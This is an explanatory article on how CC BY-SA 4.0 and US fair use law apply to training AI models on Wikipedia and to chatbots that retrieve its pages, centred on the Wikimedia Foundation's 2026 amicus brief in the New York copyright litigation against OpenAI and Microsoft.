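# The Wikimedia Foundation on copyright, CC BY-SA and training AI on Wikipedia

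## How Wikipedia's licence and fair use fit together

The Wikimedia Foundation is the US non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone may copy under an open licence. The Foundation argues that training an AI model on Wikipedia's text (adjusting the model's internal numbers as it processes large amounts of writing) is likely fair use. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The Foundation also argues that a chatbot that fetches Wikipedia's pages to answer a question should follow the licence. It made both points to a federal judge in New York in October 2026 in an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*).

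The two halves of that position are consistent, even though the text and the licence are the same in both, because an open licence grants permission, and a person who does not need permission can ignore it.

### Who owns the text

Copyright in original writing belongs first to whoever wrote it, so Wikipedia's volunteer editors hold the copyright in their contributions. Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that editors keep their rights when they save a change and transfer none to the Foundation. Some companies' rules require them to ask a website's operator before copying. Wikipedia's copyright page warns these companies that emailing the Foundation is pointless, because it does not own the articles and the editors have already given everyone permission.

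Each editor owns the copyright only in what they wrote. A long article may therefore have hundreds of copyright owners, whose contributions range from a single clause to several paragraphs. An editor who only moved a comma probably owns nothing, because such a small change is not original enough to be protected by copyright.

The permission comes from a standard licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 (CC BY-SA 4.0). Wikipedia adopted this version in June 2023, according to Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023). It had used version 3.0 since 2009 and, before that, the GNU Free Documentation License. Most of the text is still available under the GNU licence too, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *License information* for people who download the encyclopedia in bulk.

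### What CC BY-SA 4.0 permits and requires

The licence, drafted by the non-profit Creative Commons, lets anyone in the world reproduce and share the text, in whole or in part, and make and share adaptations of it, including for commercial use. Reusers pay no fee, and the editors waive any right to collect royalties as far as the law allows. The permission is irrevocable as long as the reuser keeps to the terms, so an editor who comes to dislike a later use cannot withdraw it.

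Those terms are essentially attribution and share-alike. Both apply only when the reuser *shares* the material, which the licence defines as providing it to the public in a way that needs the owner's permission. Someone who copies all of Wikipedia to a private server and shows it to nobody has used the licence but does not yet have to give credit.

**Attribution** requires the reuser to keep any author credits and copyright notice that came with the text, link to the original where practicable, say whether they changed anything, and name the licence and either link to it or include a copy. They can do this in any way that is reasonable for the medium, and a link to a page with the required information may be enough.

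Wikipedia relies heavily on that flexibility, because listing every author would often be unworkable. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of Use*, which it asks people to accept before they contribute, specify how reusers may give credit. According to Wikipedia's page *Reusing Wikipedia content*, a reuser can credit the authors by linking to the article or to a suitable stable copy elsewhere online. A link can replace a list of names because every Wikipedia article has a public history page that records each edit and the account that made it. The reuser must still name the licence and mention any changes.

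**Share-alike** applies only to people who share *adapted material*, which the licence defines as a work based on the original that translates, alters, arranges or otherwise modifies it "in a manner requiring permission" from the copyright holder. Anyone who publishes a translation, for example, must release it under CC BY-SA 4.0, a later version, or a licence that Creative Commons has approved as equivalent, so that the next person gets the same freedom. Converting a text to another file format never creates adapted material by itself. Whether a trained AI model counts as adapted material is unsettled.

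A reuser also may not add their own restrictions to the text, whether through legal terms or copy protection. A reuser who breaches any of these conditions automatically loses their rights under the licence. They regain those rights if they fix the breach within 30 days of discovering it, but the copyright owner can still seek a remedy for the breach.

### The exceptions clause

Section 2(a)(2) of the licence limits everything above. Where "Exceptions and Limitations" apply to a use, "this Public License does not apply", and the reuser does "not need to comply with its terms and conditions". The licence defines these exceptions as fair use, fair dealing (a narrower rule found in Britain and several other countries) and any other exception to copyright that applies to the use. Section 8(a) likewise bars anyone from interpreting the licence so as to put conditions on a use that the law already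 allows without permission.

If a company's copying is fair use, the licence's attribution and share-alike conditions do not apply to that copying, and the company can leave them unmet without breaching the licence.

Creative Commons published version 4.0 in November 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, so the drafters did not have chatbots in mind. Creative Commons calls the rule "a fundamental principle of CC licensing", with good reason. Anyone may quote a few lines from a book marked "all rights reserved". If an open licence could attach conditions to quoting that much, openly licensed text would in that respect be less free than the ordinary book.

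When an exception such as fair use applies, the exceptions clause makes the whole licence inapplicable, including any contractual terms. An editor who sues for breach of contract therefore meets the same obstacle as one who sues for infringement. Under the licence's opening words, a court may read it as a contract, and a contract can impose duties that copyright law does not. Some open database licences impose such duties even in countries where no copyright or similar right covers the data, but Creative Commons chose not to do this.

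### A test in three steps

It follows that the licence's conditions come last in any analysis. The questions run in this order:

1. Does the use copy anything that copyright protects, or only facts?
2. If it copies something protected, does an exception such as fair use cover the copying?
3. If no exception covers it, did the reuser meet the licence's conditions?

A "no" to the first question or a "yes" to the second ends the matter, and the licence never comes into play.

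The first question matters a great deal for an encyclopedia. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the facts and ideas free. The US Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), where a publisher had copied names and numbers out of a telephone company's directory. The company had put real work into gathering them, and lost anyway, because nobody owns a fact by having collected it. In the same way, a person who reads in Wikipedia that a battle took place in 1815 and reports the date in fresh words has taken nothing from the editors that they own. (The European Union has a separate right in databases, which can stop people from extracting even plain data in bulk. US law has no counterpart.)

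The line between idea and expression is harder to draw in fiction. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, refused to dismiss novelists' claims that ChatGPT's output infringed their rights. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag reads the opinion as suggesting that even a short summary of a popular novel very likely infringes unless it is fair use, and calls this an assault on the distinction between idea and expression. The ruling only let the claims go forward, and it concerned invented plots and characters, so it does little to help an editor who wants to claim copyright in the facts in a chemistry article.

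On the second question, US courts decide fair use case by case, and the party that did the copying has to make out the defence. Congress listed four factors for them in section 107 of the Copyright Act:

- **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts ask whether the copier has a new purpose (the usual word is "transformative") or is making the work do its old job over again, and whether the use is commercial.
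- **The nature of the copyrighted work.** It is easier to justify copying from a published factual work than from a novel or an unpublished manuscript.
- **The amount and substantiality of what the copier took.** Quality counts along with quantity. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed some 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because those words were the heart of the book.
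- **The effect on the market.** Courts consider whether such copying, if it became widespread, would cost the owner sales or licence fees.

Judges weigh the four factors together, and no single factor settles the case. This makes fair use hard to predict, which is why the Foundation's position includes the word "likely".

Other countries have different copyright exceptions instead of fair use. In the European Union, the relevant exceptions allow copying for text and data mining (automated analysis), and Luth notes that they take precedence over Creative Commons terms, as fair use does. The same use of an article can therefore need the licence in one country but not in another.

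### A quotation and a reprint

Suppose a magazine critic reviews Wikipedia's article on the French Revolution and quotes one sentence from it. If the sentence gives a date in the only natural words for it, copyright may not protect it. If the sentence has some style, the critic is copying protected expression and needs an exception. Fair use comfortably covers this. The purpose is criticism, which section 107 lists as an example of fair use. The source is factual and published, the critic took one sentence from a long article, and nobody will read the review as a replacement for the article. The critic therefore has no obligations to the editors under the licence, and the magazine may keep all rights in the review. Saying where the sentence comes from is still good journalism.

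Now suppose a publisher reprints the whole article as a chapter in a $30 book. The editors' wording is protected, and the publisher has taken all of it. Fair use looks weak here because the chapter serves the same purpose as the article, for profit, and the factual nature of the text doesn't outweigh that. The publisher could argue that a text given away for free has no market to damage. But in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways, a US appeals court recognised that people who license their work without charge can still gain economically from it, for instance through reputation.

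The publisher therefore needs the licence, and its terms are easy to meet. The publisher must print the article's web address, name CC BY-SA 4.0, say where to find the licence text, and mention any changes. It doesn't have to ask anyone or pay a fee. It may not put copy protection on the electronic edition if that stops readers from copying the chapter.

If the chapter reprints the article unchanged, share-alike adds no further requirements, and the other chapters stay under the publisher's ordinary copyright. If the publisher has the article translated, the translation is adapted material and must carry the same or a compatible licence. A rival firm could then reprint that translation without paying for it.

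### Who can sue

If the publisher leaves out the credit and does not fix the omission, its permission ends and the reprint infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen*, which is also the leading US authority on this point, the court held that a licensee who ignores the conditions of an open licence can be liable for infringement, not just breach of contract. Creative Commons reports that courts in various countries have enforced its licences and that it knows of none that has found one invalid.

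A claimant would be hard to find. Under section 501(b) of the US Copyright Act, only the owner of an exclusive right in a work may sue over its infringement. For a Wikipedia article, that means an editor whose wording appears in the copy. An editor whose paragraphs have since been rewritten by others may have no claim. The editor of a US work must also register the copyright before going to court, and registering after the infringement has begun generally rules out the fixed statutory damages that make small claims worth bringing. The editor could then claim only actual losses on text they gave away, and few volunteers would find that worth a lawyer's fee.

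The Foundation usually cannot sue for infringement of editors' copyright, because it has only the same non-exclusive permission as everyone else. Editors cannot simply authorise it to sue for them either. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the Copyright Act does not let owners choose a third party to sue for them, so the Authors Guild could not sue on its members' behalf. Creative Commons usually cannot sue either, because it is not a party to the licences it writes.

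The Wikimedia Foundation disclaims copyright in "most of the content" on Wikipedia, so it may own copyright in some of it. It could sue over text that its own staff wrote or that an editor had formally signed over to it. It also owns the Wikipedia name and logo as trademarks and can act against a company that misuses them, but trademark law gives it no control over who copies the articles.

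## Why the Foundation regards training as likely fair use

The Foundation's lawyers have said since early 2023 that training an AI model on copyrighted text is probably fair use in the United States. Much of their reasoning appears in comments that the Wikimedia Foundation (2020) sent to the US Patent and Trademark Office before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That reasoning draws on court decisions about search engines and scanned books.

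### Copying whole works to analyse them

The Patent and Trademark Office had asked whether existing law could deal with AI systems that take in large volumes of copyrighted material. The Foundation answered that it could, and cited four decisions by federal appeals courts:

- *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007): Google could copy photographs and show them as thumbnails in its image search.
- *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009): a plagiarism-detection company could store students' essays and compare new essays with them.
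- *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014): university libraries could scan whole books to build a searchable database.
- *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015): Google could scan millions of books for a commercial search service and show users short snippets.

In each case, the party that copied entire works without the owners' permission won. The courts reasoned that the copying had a new purpose because it helped people find a photograph or learn which books contain a given word, rather than giving them the works to enjoy or read.

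Training resembles this at the copying stage. The software has the model predict each next word in a passage, then adjusts the model's numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Over billions of passages, the model picks up grammar, facts and habits of style, which copyright doesn't protect. Nobody reads the copies. Creative Commons' *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023) concludes that training is generally fair use, relying on *Authors Guild v. Google* and on *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, an earlier case about image search.

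The comparison is weaker for outputs. A Google Books search returns a snippet and the book's title, while a chatbot answers in prose, which is what authors and publishers sell. Models can also sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word.

In its 2020 comments, the Foundation also urged officials to be wary of an "over-expansive interpretation" of derivative works when they consider whether a trained system is one or contains one. If a model were a derivative work of Wikipedia, it would probably be adapted material under CC BY-SA, and a company that published the model might have to release it under the same licence. The Foundation was in effect arguing against a reading of the law that could have extended share-alike to AI models.

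The Foundation also had a policy reason, which was that developers who fear lawsuits will train on works that are openly licensed or too old to be under copyright, and the older works carry the biases of their time. It wrote that a system trained only on English books published before 1923 would probably leave out a disproportionate number of authors of colour.

### The 2023 note on ChatGPT

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikilegal/Copyright Analysis of ChatGPT* (2023) is a short note for Wikipedia's volunteers from the Foundation's legal department, which labelled it preliminary. The lawyers thought it "more likely than not" that existing precedent would cover training, but with "significant uncertainty". They saw one important possible difference from the earlier cases, which was that ChatGPT might replace the works it had learned from and hurt their sales. Training might then not be fair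 use.

They also wrote that the licence on Wikipedia's text allows free copying, but that it was not clear whether copying on a massive scale without attribution would breach it.

In May 2023, after the lawyers had written the note, the US Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that the portrait's new look and meaning did not make this use transformative, because the photograph and the portrait served much the same purpose, illustrating a magazine story about Prince. Creative Commons thinks the decision supports AI developers, since training has a different purpose from the original works. The decision does help developers if a judge describes the purpose of training as finding patterns in language, but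 it helps publishers if the judge describes that purpose as producing articles and stories.

### The Copyright Office's inquiry and report

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023) opened a public inquiry on 30 August 2023. The Office asked 34 questions and received more than 10,000 comments, including the Foundation's. It published its conclusions on training in a pre-publication version of its report in May 2025.

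The Office agreed with part of the developers' argument, writing that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative" (quoted in HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report*, 2025). But it declined to call training fair use in general. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, the Office placed non-commercial research that cannot reproduce the originals among the uses most likely to be fair. It considered commercial models that generate competing works unlikely to qualify, especially if the developer took the material from pirate sites. The Office preferred to let a voluntary licensing market develop before the government stepped in.

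Wikipedia's text ranks fairly well on that scale. It is factual and free to read, and developers can lawfully download all of it. But commercial chatbots trained on it compete with it for readers, and the Office gave the most weight to competition.

### The first court rulings

*World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the three federal rulings on fair use and AI training made in 2025. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used the short case summaries in Westlaw, a legal database, to train a search tool that would compete with Westlaw. The tool did not generate text, so the case differs considerably from one about ChatGPT. By February 2026, the case was before an appeals court.

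In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled against Anthropic for keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but said this was because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

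None of these decisions binds the court in New York. They support "likely", the word the Foundation uses, and would not support anything stronger.

### The 2026 brief

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations asked Judge Stein to decide their dispute without a trial. The Foundation asked on 29 October for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the brief is 5,831 words long, under the court's limit of 6,000. Rhett Millsaps of the law firm Lex Lumina and three of the Foundation's own lawyers signed it, and the Foundation told the court that nobody else had paid for it.

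In its motion, the Foundation said it should be heard because it knows how a ruling would affect projects that use Creative Commons licences and has built machine-learning tools for years. It said this experience gave it a "more balanced approach to fair use" than either party's. It also warned that an extreme decision in either direction could threaten the open web (Bonk, 2026, *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*).

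Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports the order and names the Foundation among those who supported neither party, so the Foundation's brief was very probably one of the 56. The judge had not ruled on fair use when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

The Foundation sides with OpenAI and Microsoft on training, as does the US government, which filed a statement of interest on 1 September. Sag, a law professor who broadly agrees with the government's statement, explains that such a filing is the government's equivalent of an amicus brief but needs no permission from the court. The government wants judges to assess each use separately. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* summarises the government's view that training on copyrighted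 text does not infringe by itself, and that an owner has a claim only over some distinct use that substitutes for the protected expression. This view is firmer than the Copyright Office's sliding scale. It is also firmer than the Foundation's position, because it would leave little room for finding training unfair on the facts of a particular case.

### Scraping as part of training

Companies usually collect training text by scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. According to Rijo, the Foundation argues in its brief that scraping a page is not a "use" of the work in copyright law. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Act, because downloading a page makes a copy and the Act gives owners the right to control reproduction. The argument is stronger if it means that courts should treat downloading as a step towards training, so that it is fair whenever the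 training is. If downloading were a separate use, the company would have to justify it separately, and a stockpile of copies has no transformative purpose of its own.

The authors suing OpenAI say the company copied their works twice, first when it downloaded them and again when it trained on them. The judges in California split on whether downloading is a separate use. Alsup held that Anthropic's pirated library was a separate use and not a fair one. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose and held that they were transformative because the training was. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, also rejects treating downloading as a separate use, but would still let a judge consider a disreputable source as part of the effect on the market.

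The Foundation's lawyers had been more cautious about copies in 2023, when they wrote in the Wikilegal note that storing copyrighted works "without justification" is infringement. The two statements are compatible if later training counts as the justification. This argument is strongest for pages that anyone can open and weaker for pirated books, which the company could have bought.

Whether training is fair use makes little difference for Wikipedia's own text, because the conditions of CC BY-SA apply only to sharing. A company that scrapes the encyclopedia and trains a model on its own servers appears to stay within the licence even if a court decides that training is not fair use. This also largely settles the doubt in the 2023 note about copying without attribution. The conditions matter once the company gives the public something that contains the editors' wording, such as a dataset,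 a chatbot's answer or possibly the model itself.

The Foundation's staff have not always kept these stages apart. In March 2024 a developer, mjbommar, asked for permission to train on Wikipedia for a project to build a public-domain dataset. *Clarification regarding Wiki content* reposts the reply from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service for large-scale reusers. After consulting the legal department, Enterprise wrote that many companies with language models "may not be compliant" with the Creative Commons rules, and did not mention that fair use might excuse them. Its advice about the dataset was sound, because anyone who publishes Wikipedia's articles must pass on the licence and cannot relabel them as public domain. But its description of training is hard to reconcile with what the Foundation's lawyers had written a year earlier.

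### What the Foundation has at stake

Wikipedia itself depends on fair use. Its English edition shows film posters, album covers and company logos that it has no licence to reproduce, and editors quote from copyrighted books and articles. The Wikimedia Foundation warns people who download the encyclopedia in bulk that using such material in a different context may infringe copyright. A ruling that narrowed fair use to stop OpenAI could make some of Wikipedia's own uses harder to defend.

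The Foundation also builds machine-learning tools that help editors find gaps in Wikipedia's coverage and spot poor edits. The licence already permits copying Wikipedia's own text to train these tools. If training were not fair use, they would be at risk mainly if they used models that other developers had trained on the wider web.

Wikipedia's plot summaries of novels, films and television series are a more serious concern. In his October 2025 ruling in the authors' case against OpenAI, Judge Stein thought a reader could easily find ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel, because it repeated the plot, characters and themes. He did not decide whether the summary was fair use. Sag warns that this reasoning endangers thousands of Wikipedia articles, since editors' plot summaries repeat the same things.

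If those summaries are similar enough to infringe, the editors need fair use to protect them. They have good arguments for it, since a typical article puts the plot next to information about the book's writing and reception, is free, and is a poor substitute for reading the book. But the appeals court above Judge Stein has rejected fair use for summaries. In *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993), it ruled against a commercial guide to a television series, largely because the guide retold the episodes in great detail. The Foundation therefore has reason to want a broad reading of fair use whatever happens to OpenAI.

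### The publishers' reply

The publishers say that OpenAI copied their work without a licence and used it to build products that compete with them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the claims before Judge Stein cover 10.8 million works. The News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents news publishers, had told the Copyright Office that the law does not require its members to train their own replacements.

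If the copying was fair use, it needed no licence, but the claim about lost income is more substantial. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles. The court counted the publishers' lost licence fees against the company because a workable system for paying them already existed. News publishers can now point to a licensing market of their own. The *New York Times*, for example, agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon for AI uses, including training.

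The usual answer is that this reasoning is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if it needs permission, so a judge cannot use the missing fee to prove that it needed permission. In *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training*, the digital rights group EFF criticises the Office for counting such losses. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them, while Bibas counted the potential market for training data. Sag argues in his brief that existing deals do not prove a wider market, because companies sometimes pay for access or to avoid a lawsuit. He also argues that nobody could license text on the scale of the internet. Hendrix notes that the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency argue in another brief that training licences are workable.

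The New York appeals court has partly resolved the circularity. In *Texaco*, it counted lost licence fees only from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), it held that an owner cannot defeat a transformative use by offering to sell licences for it. The publishers' claim to licence fees therefore depends on their argument that training is not transformative.

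The publishers' strongest argument is that a model trained on their articles produces so much similar writing that it lowers the value of the originals, even when no output copies any of them. Lawyers call this market dilution. Chhabria thought it could often defeat fair use. Alsup disagreed and compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

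Sag objects that dilution is a speculative, collective harm, and that individual copyrights are poorly suited to addressing it. This fits the ordinary rule that copyright protects a work from being copied but does not protect its author from competition. But the competing AI systems could not have been built without copying the work, which is why the Foundation's lawyers made their 2023 view depend on whether ChatGPT replaces the works it was trained on.

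Critics of fair use have applied the same argument to Wikipedia. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) cites it as an example of what society loses when courts count only the gains from AI, because chatbots that learned from Wikipedia now compete with it. The loss is real, but it is hard to base a claim over training on it, because Wikipedia charges nothing for its text and gave developers permission to copy it, so it has no sales or licence fees to recover. In its brief, the Foundation sides with publishers on a later stage, when a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question.

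## Why the Foundation says chatbots that retrieve pages must follow the licence

A language model on its own can draw only on its training text, so it cannot report events after the developer collected that text. In early 2023, OpenAI addressed this by letting ChatGPT search the web. OpenAI calls the feature Browse, Microsoft calls its own version web grounding, and the publishers suing them use the engineers' term, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The Foundation argues that using web pages this way is probably not fair use, and that a chatbot answering from Wikipedia's text must therefore credit the editors and keep the text under the same licence.

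### From the question to the answer

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) and PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describe how Browse works:

1. A user asks a question, and ChatGPT turns it into a search query. "When does MoMA open today" might become "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". Nobody has copied a web page yet.
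2. The query goes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which checks an index that Microsoft made earlier by copying pages. Bing returns links and short snippets, which are further copies.
3. ChatGPT decides which pages look relevant and requests them. Each page that arrives is a new copy.
4. The software picks out relevant excerpts and puts them into the model's input beside the question. This copies the excerpts again, but the user doesn't see them.
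5. The model writes an answer with links to its sources. If the answer repeats a page's wording, the company has copied that wording once more and has now shown it to a member of the public.

OpenAI says that more than 96% of the Browse copies the publishers complain about were only Bing's snippets, and that it never requested the pages they came from.

If a newspaper reserves all its rights, each of these copies of its articles needs a legal justification. Wikipedia's editors have already permitted copying, and the licence's conditions apply only to sharing, so they can matter only at step 5. The licence's definition of sharing covers material that people can access "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". That fits a chatbot that anyone can open, though a company might object that an answer shown to one person is not public.

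### The Foundation's argument

The Foundation's main argument against retrieval is that a chatbot gives the answer itself, so the reader has less reason to visit the page, whereas a search engine shows a line or two and sends the reader there. Rijo reports that the Foundation's motion accused retrieval of "disturbing the flow of information between human authors and audiences". According to Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026), the Foundation wants chatbots to need the rights holders' permission to reproduce protected material.

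In fair use terms, this is an argument about purpose and market. The page and the answer serve the same purpose, informing a reader about the same subject, and the answer can replace the page. Two New York decisions support this argument. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a judge rejected the fair use defence of a service that scraped news sites and sent excerpts to subscribers, very few of whom clicked through to the articles. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the appeals court ruled against a service that let clients search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the search had a somewhat new purpose, but thought the clips gave clients nearly everything they wanted from Fox.

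The Google Books decision supports the opposite conclusion. The same appeals court recognised that a snippet might satisfy someone who only wanted a historical fact, and so lose the author a sale, but held that copyright does not protect against that loss. Many people visit an encyclopedia for such facts. Losing a visit because a chatbot supplied a date may hurt Wikipedia, but a court is unlikely to count that against fair use unless the answer also replaces the editors' writing.

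The Foundation extends its argument to newer methods that serve the same purpose as retrieval. For example, a system might load whole pages into the model instead of excerpts, or follow links through a site as a person would. If the objection is that the answer replaces the page, it should not matter how the text reached the model.

### One paragraph, three answers

Suppose a Wikipedia article about a lighthouse contains this invented passage:

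The lighthouse was built in 1874 on a reef where eleven ships had already been lost, and it burned paraffin for almost half a century. In 1921 its last keeper, tired of hauling fuel up 212 steps, persuaded the harbour board to switch to electricity.

A user asks about the lighthouse's history, and the chatbot retrieves the article. The table shows what the licence would require of three possible answers if fair use did not cover them.

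| Answer | Attribution | Share-alike |
|---|---|---|
| The passage, word for word | Link to the article and identify the licence | No, because the text is unchanged |
| "The lighthouse went up in 1874 on a reef that had already sunk eleven ships, and it ran on paraffin for nearly fifty years. In 1921 the last keeper, tired of carrying fuel up 212 steps, persuaded the harbour board to install electric light." | The same, plus a note that the wording differs, if the paraphrase copies protected expression | Yes, if the paraphrase is adapted material |
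| "The lighthouse dates from 1874 and has had electric light since 1921." | None | None |

A chatbot answer that repeats two sentences of a long article word for word copies protected writing, but it might still be fair use. The Foundation's argument is stronger here than it would be against a critic quoting the article, because the chatbot uses the passage to inform readers, as the article does, and adds no comment on it. If the licence applies, a link beside the passage credits the editors. The company could argue that the link also meets the requirement to name the licence, since every article names it at the foot of the page, but under Wikipedia's guidance reusers should name it themselves. A single link in a long list of sources would be harder to defend if nothing showed which sentences came from Wikipedia.

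The paraphrase is the most uncertain of the three. It changes most of the words but keeps the order, the details and the story about the keeper. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the New York appeals court held that most of a company's English abstracts of Japanese news articles infringed because they followed the originals closely. More recently, a judge in the same district as Judge Stein refused to dismiss publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that the publishers alleged that its chatbot paraphrased heavily as well as copying phrases, and that the judge considered only what was original in the publishers' presentation of the facts.

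Judge Stein has treated looser summaries differently. He contrasted ChatGPT's summaries of novels with its summaries of news articles, which differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure (Hussain and Gordils, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The lighthouse paraphrase has much the same length and structure as its source, so it is closer to the abstracts in *Nihon Keizai*.

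If the paraphrase is adapted material, share-alike makes it harder for a chatbot to blend several pages into one answer, as chatbots often do. The company cannot put a newspaper's wording under CC BY-SA without the newspaper's consent, so it would have to keep the material from Wikipedia separate or get permission for the rest. But share-alike might require less than it appears to, because it governs the licence that an adapter puts on their own contribution. In the United States, nobody owns copyright in text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship, so the company may have no rights in the new wording to license. It still could not use its terms of service to stop people from reusing what belongs to the editors.

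In an earlier ruling that OpenAI quotes, Judge Stein held that works are not substantially similar "when their only similarity concerns general or underlying facts and ideas". If the chatbot gave only the two dates, without a link, the editors would have no claim, so the Foundation can only ask for credit. That limits its argument considerably, because a company can retrieve Wikipedia's pages as often as it likes without owing the editors anything if its answers contain only facts in new wording.

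### Training, retrieval and recital from memory

Training and retrieval both begin with a copy of a page, so the reason one is fair and the other isn't must lie in what the company does with that copy. Removing one article from the training data would hardly change the model, but a chatbot that couldn't retrieve that article might give a wrong answer about the lighthouse, or none at all. Retrieval uses a particular page when someone wants what is on it, so the answer is far more likely to replace that page.

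The publishers draw a different conclusion from the first half of this comparison. They argue that OpenAI and Microsoft had no justification for training on news, since the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need it to generalise (summarised in PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The small contribution of each article therefore helps a developer on the question of substitution, but may hurt it when it has to justify copying the article.

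OpenAI defends fetching pages in much the same way as it defends training on them. It says that the copies Browse makes are internal and are used to extract facts, which nobody owns. It relies on cases such as *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a games company copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. If that comparison holds, fetching a page is as defensible as training on it, and a claim arises only when the answer contains protected writing. The US government's approach also separates internal copying from public output, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

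Drawing the line here works better than drawing it between training and retrieval, because it also covers a model that recites an article from memory. If ChatGPT produced the lighthouse passage word for word without searching the web, the reader would get the same text and the editors would have the same claim. A ruling that training was fair use would not settle whether that answer was also fair use, and OpenAI accepts in a footnote that a claim about a particular output "would require a separate analysis of copyright infringement".

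Models seem to recite news articles only rarely. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the longest passages that either side identified were 29 and 43 words long. The publishers' experts then used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to recite the articles. According to OpenAI, they got partial reproductions of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, averaging less than 4.4% of each article's text. The rate for Wikipedia could be higher, because models memorise text more readily when it is repeated in their training data, and many websites carry copies of Wikipedia's articles.

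When a model does recite text from memory, attribution is harder than with retrieval, because the model usually has no record of where the words came from. A chatbot that has just fetched a page has the address and can print it. The Foundation's demand for credit is therefore most practical for retrieval, the case it chose to argue about.

### What OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers say

OpenAI argues that Browse is a research tool, with a different purpose from an article meant to engage readers. It adds that the articles are factual, that it takes only limited excerpts, and that the model limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. It relies on Google Books for its argument about market harm, and on the economist Avi Goldfarb, who found that adopting ChatGPT did not affect people's visits to the publishers' websites.

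OpenAI also argues, as a fallback, that the publishers gave it an implied licence. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may fetch. OpenAI announced in March 2023 how sites could use the file to refuse ChatGPT's browsing, and the *New York Times* waited nearly a year to do so. OpenAI says it could infer consent until then. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Microsoft, which told the court that publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" and no evidence that it had replaced their work.

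The publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. They say that retrieval has the same purpose as the articles, to deliver news to readers, and that the companies must prove there is no market harm. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they also use a remark by Microsoft's own lead counsel against the company, that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question", whereas a search engine gives a list of links.

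The implied licence argument would be weak against Wikipedia's editors. They have granted an express licence that covers copying and sets conditions on sharing, and a company could hardly infer from an open robots.txt file that they had dropped those conditions.

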